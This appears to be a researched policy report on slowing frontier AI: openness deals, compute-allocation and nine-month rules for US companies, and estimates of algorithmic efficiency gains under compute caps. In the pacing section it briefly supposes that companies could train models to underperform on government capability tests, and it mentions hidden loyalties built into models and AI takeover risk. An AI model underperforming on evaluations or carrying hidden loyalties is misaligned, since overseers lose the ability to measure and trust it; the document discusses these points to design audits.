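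Openness weakens the incentive to find efficiency gains. Today a company that discovers a better algorithm can use it to beat its rivals until they catch up. If the discovery becomes public at once, the company pays for the research and all its competitors benefit. The plan gives the example of neuralese, model reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to keep reasoning readable, but each company has a reason to work on alternatives in case a rival develops them first. Under total openness, each company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would gain little from making its own.

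In the plan, this incentive is a second line of defence. The United States and China would also limit algorithmic progress directly and could ban particular methods. The AI Futures Project guesses very roughly that 67% of algorithms would leak to secret projects under full openness, 47% if only researchers, approved reports and finished models could leave the site, and 14% if researchers had to stay there. It accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

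Some practical experience supports the claim that openness helps regulators. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and recently questioned several companies about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could remove anything they liked from the published answers. If research were open, outsiders could look at what a company was doing. The post concludes that governments will probably have to settle for audits, because full openness would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China.

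#### Whether openness would slow the search

A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement argues that the plan underrates first-mover advantage, since a company can profit from being first even if its rivals soon learn the method. Another reports a podcast discussion in which Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, considered the objection that compulsory publication might attract researchers to the work because they want recognition for their discoveries. Early on, DeepMind and OpenAI had to allow publication to recruit. Dean found the objection compelling and said that slowing algorithmic progress would have to rely mainly on regulation rather than openness.

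Scale-dependent improvements raise a further problem, because the company with the most chips benefits most from them even after they are published. The largest developers would still have a reason to fund research into them. Openness would discourage these developers less than it would small companies, whose advantage often lies in knowing something that others do not.

Restricting research would therefore depend mainly on direct regulation, which another commenter expects to fail. The commenter imagines an Indian company that describes a new training dataset too vaguely for anyone to copy it exactly, while academics suspect that the dataset has made the company's model smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 staff raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States are using something similar. The commenter thinks such regulation would at most halve the pace of progress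 and would reward the countries most willing to bend the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related objection, that openness only reveals a dangerous practice, and whether states ban it depends on which of them has more bargaining power.

The commenter who imagined the Indian case would prefer governments to destroy many of the existing chips and the factories that make them, arguing that physical objects are easier to control than ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as its own plan or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if nobody else had many.

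#### Openness, secrecy and power

Another participant in the same discussion instead wants secrecy, enforced by legal penalties for spreading new AI methods similar to those for military radar and nuclear weapons. One of the scenario's writers answered that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though he was open to them if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Secrecy would also be weaker in a deal between rivals, because if American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm and each could secretly run it.

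The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that openness protects against concentrated power. Published algorithms would help smaller companies and other countries keep up, and public training records would make it hard for a company or government to build hidden loyalties into a model. Forethought warns that openness could also strengthen China, which would nearly match the United States in compute and fully match it in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, Forethought fears that China might win the race and that this could produce a single global dictator. It considers this objection far from decisive, because it thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

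Forethought's main objection is that all the new compute would make an explosion in AI capabilities much faster if the deal broke down. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes such an explosion about five times faster, it calculates that the explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. At the 2040 speed, a year's progress might take less than a day. The published algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the agreement could immediately use every method that regulators had banned. A reader of Forethought's essay replies that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available, so the largest of these figures are probably too high.

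The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless the other country keeps sending an encrypted signal, so each country can destroy the other's chips if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a president would carry out the threat, because stopping the cheating country from quickly rebuilding would also require destroying its chip factories and robots, which make up most of the economy in this scenario. A few days' hesitation could be enough for the cheating country to win.

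Forethought instead leans towards starting by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. Its proposal resembles Plan A*, except that governments would also control the pace of software progress. Forethought thinks the main drawback is that progress through software is probably less safe than progress through compute. Software progress is also likely to leak to secret projects, so Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only with a lot of compute, because a small secret project could not use them even if it stole them. Favouring these methods would make compute limits more reliable.

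All these disputes assume that governments have already agreed to a deal. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's writers themselves put the chance of anything like it at 5 to 20%.

### Pacing American companies by law

The United States could slow its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals, the result of less than a week's work, that the government could adopt alone. These proposals would control how companies divide their compute and which models may help with research, rather than limit the size of a training run.

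The compute rule would require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for training and developing better models. Companies could still earn money from their existing models, but they would have far less compute for finding and testing efficiency gains.

A company could get round the customer requirement by selling access to another firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check the accounts. The proposal wouldn't stop every efficiency gain, because engineers could still find ways to run finished models with less compute.

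Because the research must be published, auditors don't have to decide whether it counts as safety research. A company that used this part of its compute to improve its models would be using its own compute and sharing the results with every competitor. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising the share to 25% once the rules work. It would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, because total openness might push them to do safety research on outdated systems. They could not withhold everything, since that would defeat the purpose.

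The percentages let the amount of compute spent on development grow with a company's total compute. If a company spends half its compute on developing better models and the rule cuts this to 5%, tripling its total compute every year would bring development back to its original amount after about two years. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the percentages if progress were too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records.

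Under the other proposal, companies could use an AI model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This targets the feedback by which better models find better methods. The faster models improve, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one, so the rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. The delay would also mean that the public usually had access to a model before its developer could use it for research.

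#### The modelled effects

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the compute rule with its own forecasting model. It assumed that the rule begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. It also assumed that companies devote 5% of their compute to developing more capable models, and that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. Under these assumptions, the rule lengthens the period between automated coding and superintelligence, but most of the extra time comes while AI systems are relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when it thinks the risks are higher and AI systems can help more with safety research.

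Under the nine-month rule, the model projects faster progress at low levels of capability than under the compute rule, and slower progress at high levels. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how much compute and AI labour contribute to research, so they are better evidence of how the two rules differ than of how long any delay would last. The group's preferred long-term system would instead limit the risk that each company may create, which requires a competent and independent body of risk assessors.

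#### Enforcement, abuse and China

Under both rules, auditors would have to decide whether a particular use of a model counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project considers this workable after some trial and error, and would remove the exceptions for testing and safety work if companies exploited them. The rules would interfere less with research than the draft treaty would, because scientists could still work on any question, though with less compute and older AI assistants.

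Rules on compute also give officials less room for abuse than judgements about risk do. A government that dislikes one company can more easily call its safety measures inadequate than claim that it used 60% of its compute to serve customers when the records show 70%. The same percentages apply to every frontier company.

The main objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. Chinese developers depend partly on distilling American models and copying American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow them too. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. American companies also cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence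 services, so in a race China could obtain the most capable systems soon after their release. A slower pace would give companies time to improve security.

The group estimates that domestic pacing can gain a year or so at most. The rules also do not restrain companies outside the frontier group. Under the domestic plan, only safety research would be published, partly to avoid giving those companies and China the best American methods.

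## How fast efficiency improves when compute is held fixed

A regulator who plans to lower a cap has to decide how quickly to do so. Most of the proposals above assume that efficiency triples every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Small experiments that hold compute fixed give lower figures, between about 1.5× and 2×. The figures differ mainly because they include different kinds of gains, only some of which would continue under a cap.

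### How researchers measure the rate

The basic way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a level of capability, find the least training compute anyone has used to reach it, and check again a year later. The data are limited because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models reach the top of a benchmark (a standard test) so quickly that few tests can track progress over many years.

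Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, describes two common approaches. In one, researchers plot the model that used the least compute at each capability level and use the slope of the line as the yearly rate of improvement. This requires few assumptions, but the result can depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

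Other researchers fit one equation to many models at once. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. In simplified form, their equation is:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

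The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, where extra compute changes the raw score very little. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and that shared progress between the first and last periods of their data was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. In the equation, that progress is a period effect of about 0.69, because 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5. The two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain from shared methods was equivalent to a little more than three times as much compute each year. The equation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in every run, however large.

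Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same result. These experiments are expensive, so most use very small models.

### Why the published estimates differ

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues analysed language models built between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6×, and also reports that the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year. The 3× estimate is historical and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× on updated data.

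Ho has since written that the study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. One source of bias is that developers with better methods may also train larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of methods from the effect of size.

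Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, published much higher figures in December 2025. For each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach it fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was close to 60×. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2× to 30,000×.

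One critic objected that two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model that matched them would look like a big advance. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong. The critic still considered the method unreliable because small choices about the data changed the answers so much. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

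Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate counts all training compute, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from one day to the next. A comparison of two OpenAI models supports a lower rate. Gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a knowledge test with the same training compute, which works out to 2× to 5× a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the group's work up to September 2026 and gives no newer overall rate.

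These estimates include gains that depend on other models or on growing compute. Scher's estimate measures how quickly developers can match a score that an earlier model has already reached, often with help from that model. The 2024 study covers years when the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Neither directly shows how fast efficiency would improve if nobody could train a larger model.

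### How much of the gain came from larger runs

Ho points out that a steady tenfold gain each year would be strange. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models are built in broadly similar ways. Ho suggests that part of the measured gain comes from better data and part from larger runs, which get more out of a few older inventions.

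Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study implied a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find the inventions responsible. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss after each change.

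Most changes mattered little. A better way of encoding the position of each word cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside the network, cut it by 1.17. Changing the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, cut it by 1.67. When the researchers reversed four improvements made since 2017 at the same time, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. They suggest that reversing one improvement at a time exaggerates its value because the older part does not fit the rest of the model, just as a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T.

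They then compared the Transformer with the older LSTM architecture at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Using ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's loss above 1.9 but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the Transformer's lead grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply a compute gap of about 77 times at 2017 run sizes.

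The researchers found another gain of this kind in revised advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The Kaplan scaling laws of 2020 favoured larger models, but the 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves a factor of only 1.07 at 10^18 FLOP, but about 3.4 at 10^22 and nearly 18 at 10^24.

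The original version of the paper added up these effects using the growing run sizes of notable models and found a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, 91% of that gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Forethought reports that the total falls to 155× if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP for the whole period.

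Over eight years, a gain of 21,400× is 14.4 doublings, or one every 6.7 months, and a gain of 155× is 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months. The yearly rates are about 3.5× and 1.9×. Both gains come from the same inventions, but in the first case developers used them in ever larger training runs.

#### How far to trust the 13-month figure

The 13-month figure includes the switch to the Transformer, which developers can make only once. Without that switch, the gain at 10^18 FLOP would be much smaller. The four improvements the researchers tested together saved a factor of 1.33. The researchers credit mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only part of the network, with another factor of two. Together with the Chinchilla correction, which adds little at this size, that is less than a threefold gain in eight years, or about 14% a year. This estimate excludes gains from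 better data and post-training.

Forethought warns that the doubling time would differ at another fixed amount of compute. The measured rate also depends on the baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no new inventions. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

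The 21,400× total also rests on a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, or below 10^17 for the LSTM, while the conclusions reach 10^23. In a revision of the paper from the second half of 2026, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM further, and their total at 2023 run sizes fell from 6,930× to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×. In both versions, the two gains that grow with compute account for most of the total.

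Some evidence suggests that growing compute matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2× saving, but Forethought cites two studies that found savings of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, both increasing with compute. Mertens and colleagues, using a different method, found that compute explained 88% of the performance of the best model in their last period. Frontier training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold in their data, while shared progress was worth only 7.5×. Their data end in March 2025 and count only the compute implied by a model's size and training text, so they miss much of the later progress from reinforcement learning.

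### What small experiments at fixed compute show

The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026. It took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12× over the six years, and better recipes improved it 3.7×. Using both together improved it 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, much less than the 44× that comes from multiplying the two gains.

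The result probably understates progress in larger runs, because some recipes include changes that help only with longer texts or more compute. The experiments also left out post-training and new sources of text. But the result may overstate the value of better data. Careful filtering helps small models a great deal because they have little room for poor text, while large models can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites research finding that filtering stops helping once a run is large enough. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed archive.

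In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes a rough check using the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training that model in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, software that uses chips better for 2.5, better learning algorithms for five and better data for eight. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, so only they matter under a cap set in FLOP. Together they give a 40× improvement in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, but the resulting rate is close to the experimental result.

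The distinction may also explain some of the higher estimates from industry. Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that his figure includes some of the work of keeping a growing number of chips busy, which companies also count as growth in compute.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to think these experiments underestimate the rate. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. Ho adds that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. McCandlish's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models below 10^26 FLOP fits this pattern. No one has measured how quickly post-training improves at fixed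 compute, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use. A rate of 1.5× to 2× is therefore a reasonable estimate for pre-training, but probably too low for everything developers do.

### Why catch-up rates may overstate gains under a cap

Developers can catch up partly through distillation. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers who count only the student's compute record this as an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold.

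Distillation alone does not raise the highest capability that a given amount of compute can produce. Ho explains that if developers have trained models only up to 10^25 FLOP, a student model can approach the best of them with much less compute, but distillation does not allow another run of 10^25 FLOP to surpass them. A universal cap would rule out larger teacher models, so these gains would end once students had caught up with the best existing models.

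Developers could still use models trained before a cap to teach new ones, however. Suppose governments capped runs at 10^24 FLOP when the best models had used 10^26. At Scher's median rate of 16× a year, developers could match those models within the cap in about 20 months. Learning from older models would not take them past the old frontier, so further progress would have to come from other improvements. Rules that counted the compute used to generate training data, as the EU's AI Act does, would also remove some of the apparent saving in compute.

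Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, or roughly sevenfold a year, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared progress across all models was only 7.5-fold over a similar period. The two larger figures reflect the best result that any one developer achieved, and the researchers list access to teacher models among the possible reasons for a developer's advantage. Their data do not separate distillation from other techniques, so they cannot show how much of the gap would disappear under a universal cap.

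### How far a cap would have to fall

To hold effective compute constant while efficiency improves by a factor of m each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP must fall after t years to

cap = 10^24 / m^t

The table applies this to the main estimates. The last column gives the time until the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP, the size below which the draft treaty lets developers train without approval.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Cap after five years | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 |
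|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Core learning algorithm only, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3 × 10^23 | 18 years |
| 1.57× | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, *pretraining progress is mostly data* | 10^23 | 10 years |
| 1.9× | 13-month doubling at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought | 4 × 10^22 | 7 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 4 × 10^21 | 4 years |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 best guess, Epoch AI | 10^19 | 2 years |

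The rate of improvement determines what kind of enforcement is possible. A single H100 chip at full speed would need about 15 months for a run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP, six or seven weeks for 4 × 10^21, and less than three hours for 10^19. If efficiency improves 1.9× a year, inspectors who track groups of chips could still enforce the cap after five years, since even 16 H100s would need about a month for a forbidden run. At 10× a year, anyone with one H100 could by then break the cap in less than three hours.

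Errors in the estimated rate compound. If a regulator lowers the cap by a factor of 1.9 each year but efficiency triples each year, developers will have about ten times the intended effective compute after five years. If efficiency improves 10× a year, they will have about 4,000 times the intended amount. If the regulator instead plans for 3× a year when the true rate is 1.9×, the cap after five years will be about ten times lower than necessary.

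Lowering a compute cap may reduce the gain from new methods. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of four in a run of 10^24 FLOP, but only by a factor of three in a run a third of that size. If the cap was 10^24 FLOP, the regulator can restore the old level of effective compute by cutting it to a third instead of a quarter. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction both saved more in larger runs, but nobody knows whether the next important method will.

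The regulator could update its estimate every year by repeating the September experiment at the size of the cap, comparing models trained with the latest methods against models trained with methods from the year the cap began. Going by the cost DeepSeek reported for V3, one run at 10^24 FLOP would take roughly $2 million, and a useful comparison would need several runs. Companies would have to hand over their unpublished methods, or the test would miss the most advanced ones.

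The schedules in the table also assume that the yearly rate stays the same, which may not hold once AI systems do more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this possibility with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI researchers. A key quantity in the model is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress slows down if this number stays below one, and speeds up without additional compute if it is above one and AI also learns to do new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's central estimate of the number is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerated in 49% of simulations.

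The result depends mainly on the measured rate of efficiency gain. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations that used the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those that used the fastest fifth. Tadepalli takes these rates from published estimates, so if larger training runs produced much of the past gain, the probability of acceleration under a cap is below 49%. The model also leaves out the compute researchers need to train AI models and test ideas, which a cap might restrict.

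## Whether a cap also slows the research that produces efficiency gains

A regulator can lower a cap more gradually if the cap slows research as well as training. The effect on research depends on how much compute useful experiments need and on whether AI systems can replace experiments with reasoning.

### How much compute past innovations took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first study to measure this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence. The study lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. These range from the Transformer to new ways of splitting text into pieces and dividing a model among chips.

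For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study used about 10^23 FLOP. The largest total, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, was for a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several words at once.

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't need a full training run to check that the model still learns. But they may need a lot of hardware. One 2021 technique for spreading a model across processors was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100 chips.

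Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap, one on the operations that a researcher or company may use in a given period and the other on the chips they may own. Capping operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping chips at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" progress in algorithms.

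The list supports that conclusion for high caps, but less so for low ones. Thirteen of the 36 innovations are faster ways to do a mathematically identical calculation. They mainly save time, memory or money, so they are of little use to a developer who must stay under a FLOP limit. The table gives counts with and without those 13.

| Limit on all the experiments in one paper | Innovations still possible, out of 36 | Without the 13 faster calculations, out of 23 |
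|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (GPT-2's training compute) | 21 | 9 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 12 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 16 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 23 |

The draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would not have blocked any of them. Two-thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP, the size below which the treaty requires no approval. These figures are totals for all the experiments in a paper, so the individual runs were even smaller.

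The cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked mainly the newest work. All eight 2024 innovations exceeded it, seven by a factor of more than 30. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year, while the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

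However, researchers may not need all the compute they use. In the data, projects with faster hardware also used more operations, which suggests that researchers use more compute partly because it is available. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small systems. Barnett therefore thinks the count overstates the effect of a cap.

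Other omissions instead make the count understate the compute used. It includes only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and early trials, which may have taken far more compute. Only some of the papers tested their method at large scale, and later teams often did the larger tests. The Transformer's inventors could show on eight chips that their design worked, but not how much its advantage would grow in larger runs.

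The study also excludes closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all post-training. In 2025, Barnett thought that post-training experiments might be cheaper because post-training used much less compute, but warned that this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning. This growth in spending makes the study's count a weaker guide to current research.

### A model in which experiments set the pace

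A count of past innovations can't show how fast new ones would appear if experimental compute stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research that can answer this question. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

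In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency multiplier and C is training compute. The multiplier grows according to

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If it is below 1, doubling the experiments less than doubles the pace of research. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

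growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it. It stays constant only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which means that efficiency improves almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI agents will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

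The researchers tested part of their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the AI models differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, as the researchers' model requires. This is evidence about how compute affects capability, but not about the assumption that matters most for a cap, which is that experiments determine how fast methods improve.

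#### What happens when experimental compute stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues study slower growth, not a freeze, but their equation covers both. If E is constant, the growth rate of efficiency starts at some value g and then falls in proportion to 1/A^β. A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year, βg times its starting value, and the multiplier is

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The table uses g = 1.1 a year, an initial growth rate equivalent to tripling each year. No one has measured β precisely, so the table covers three values.

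| | Old trend | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after 1 year | 3× | 2.6× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| Gain after 5 years | 243× | 32× | 14× | 6.5× |
| Gain after 10 years | 59,000× | 200× | 42× | 12× |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 6 years | 17 years | 56 years | about 900 years |

A freeze slows efficiency gains little in the first year but a great deal after five years. By then, efficiency improves by only 18% a year if β is 1, and by 34% if β is 0.5. To hold effective compute constant, a regulator who started with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower the cap after five years to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP if β is 1, or 7 × 10^22 if β is 0.5. On the old trend, the cap would have to fall to 4 × 10^21.

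These results apply to a limit on a developer's total compute. A cap on single runs stops C from growing but does not limit E. In the model, the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of C plus 0.95 times the growth rate of E. If both had been growing equally fast, a cap on C alone would remove about half of the growth, and the other half would continue as long as the company kept buying chips. Giving up larger runs would also free some compute for experiments, though not much if Whitfill and colleagues are right that training uses about a tenth of research compute.

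The model assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a run of any size. Methods that work best in large runs would help a developer less under either kind of cap, so the remaining growth would probably be slower than this calculation suggests.

### Whether research labour can replace experiments

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute (E) is the only constraint on progress, so researchers have no effect. They acknowledge that this rules out AI systems speeding up research without more hardware. In an appendix, they include researchers by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. With staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

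Labour matters much more if experimental compute stops growing. Efficiency growth then settles at 0.95 × 0.67 times the growth rate of labour, or about 35% a year if staff grows 1.6-fold a year. To keep efficiency tripling every year, research labour would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year. No company can hire people that fast for long, but it could add automated researchers much faster.

AI researchers run on chips too, so a cap on total compute would limit how many of them a company can use. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The same equations give a five-year gain of about 21× for β = 1 and 45× for β = 0.5, compared with 6.5× and 14× without the extra researchers. A total cap would still slow progress, but much less. Progress would not accelerate, because 0.95 × 0.67 is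 about 0.64, and acceleration in Tadepalli's model also requires this product to reach one.

This version of the model allows labour to replace experiments without limit. Many economists instead describe inputs that replace each other only partly, as when a factory hires more workers but has no machines for them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what that would mean for AI research. A parameter called ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour with fixed compute can speed up research by at most

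2^(1/|ρ|)

The limit is about 6 times the current pace if ρ is −0.4, the value Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing. It is about 32 times at −0.2 and 100 times at −0.15. There is no limit if ρ is zero, which is the version with α above.

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, mainly because estimates from factories are a poor guide. Those estimates usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by several powers of ten. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers faster or more intelligent. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

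Forethought also argues that experiments need less compute as methods improve. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same capability level on the same chips. It could also stop failing experiments earlier, design better ones, or make progress through data and software around the model. In an essay it describes as a rough note, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that AI systems will raise effective compute a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware.

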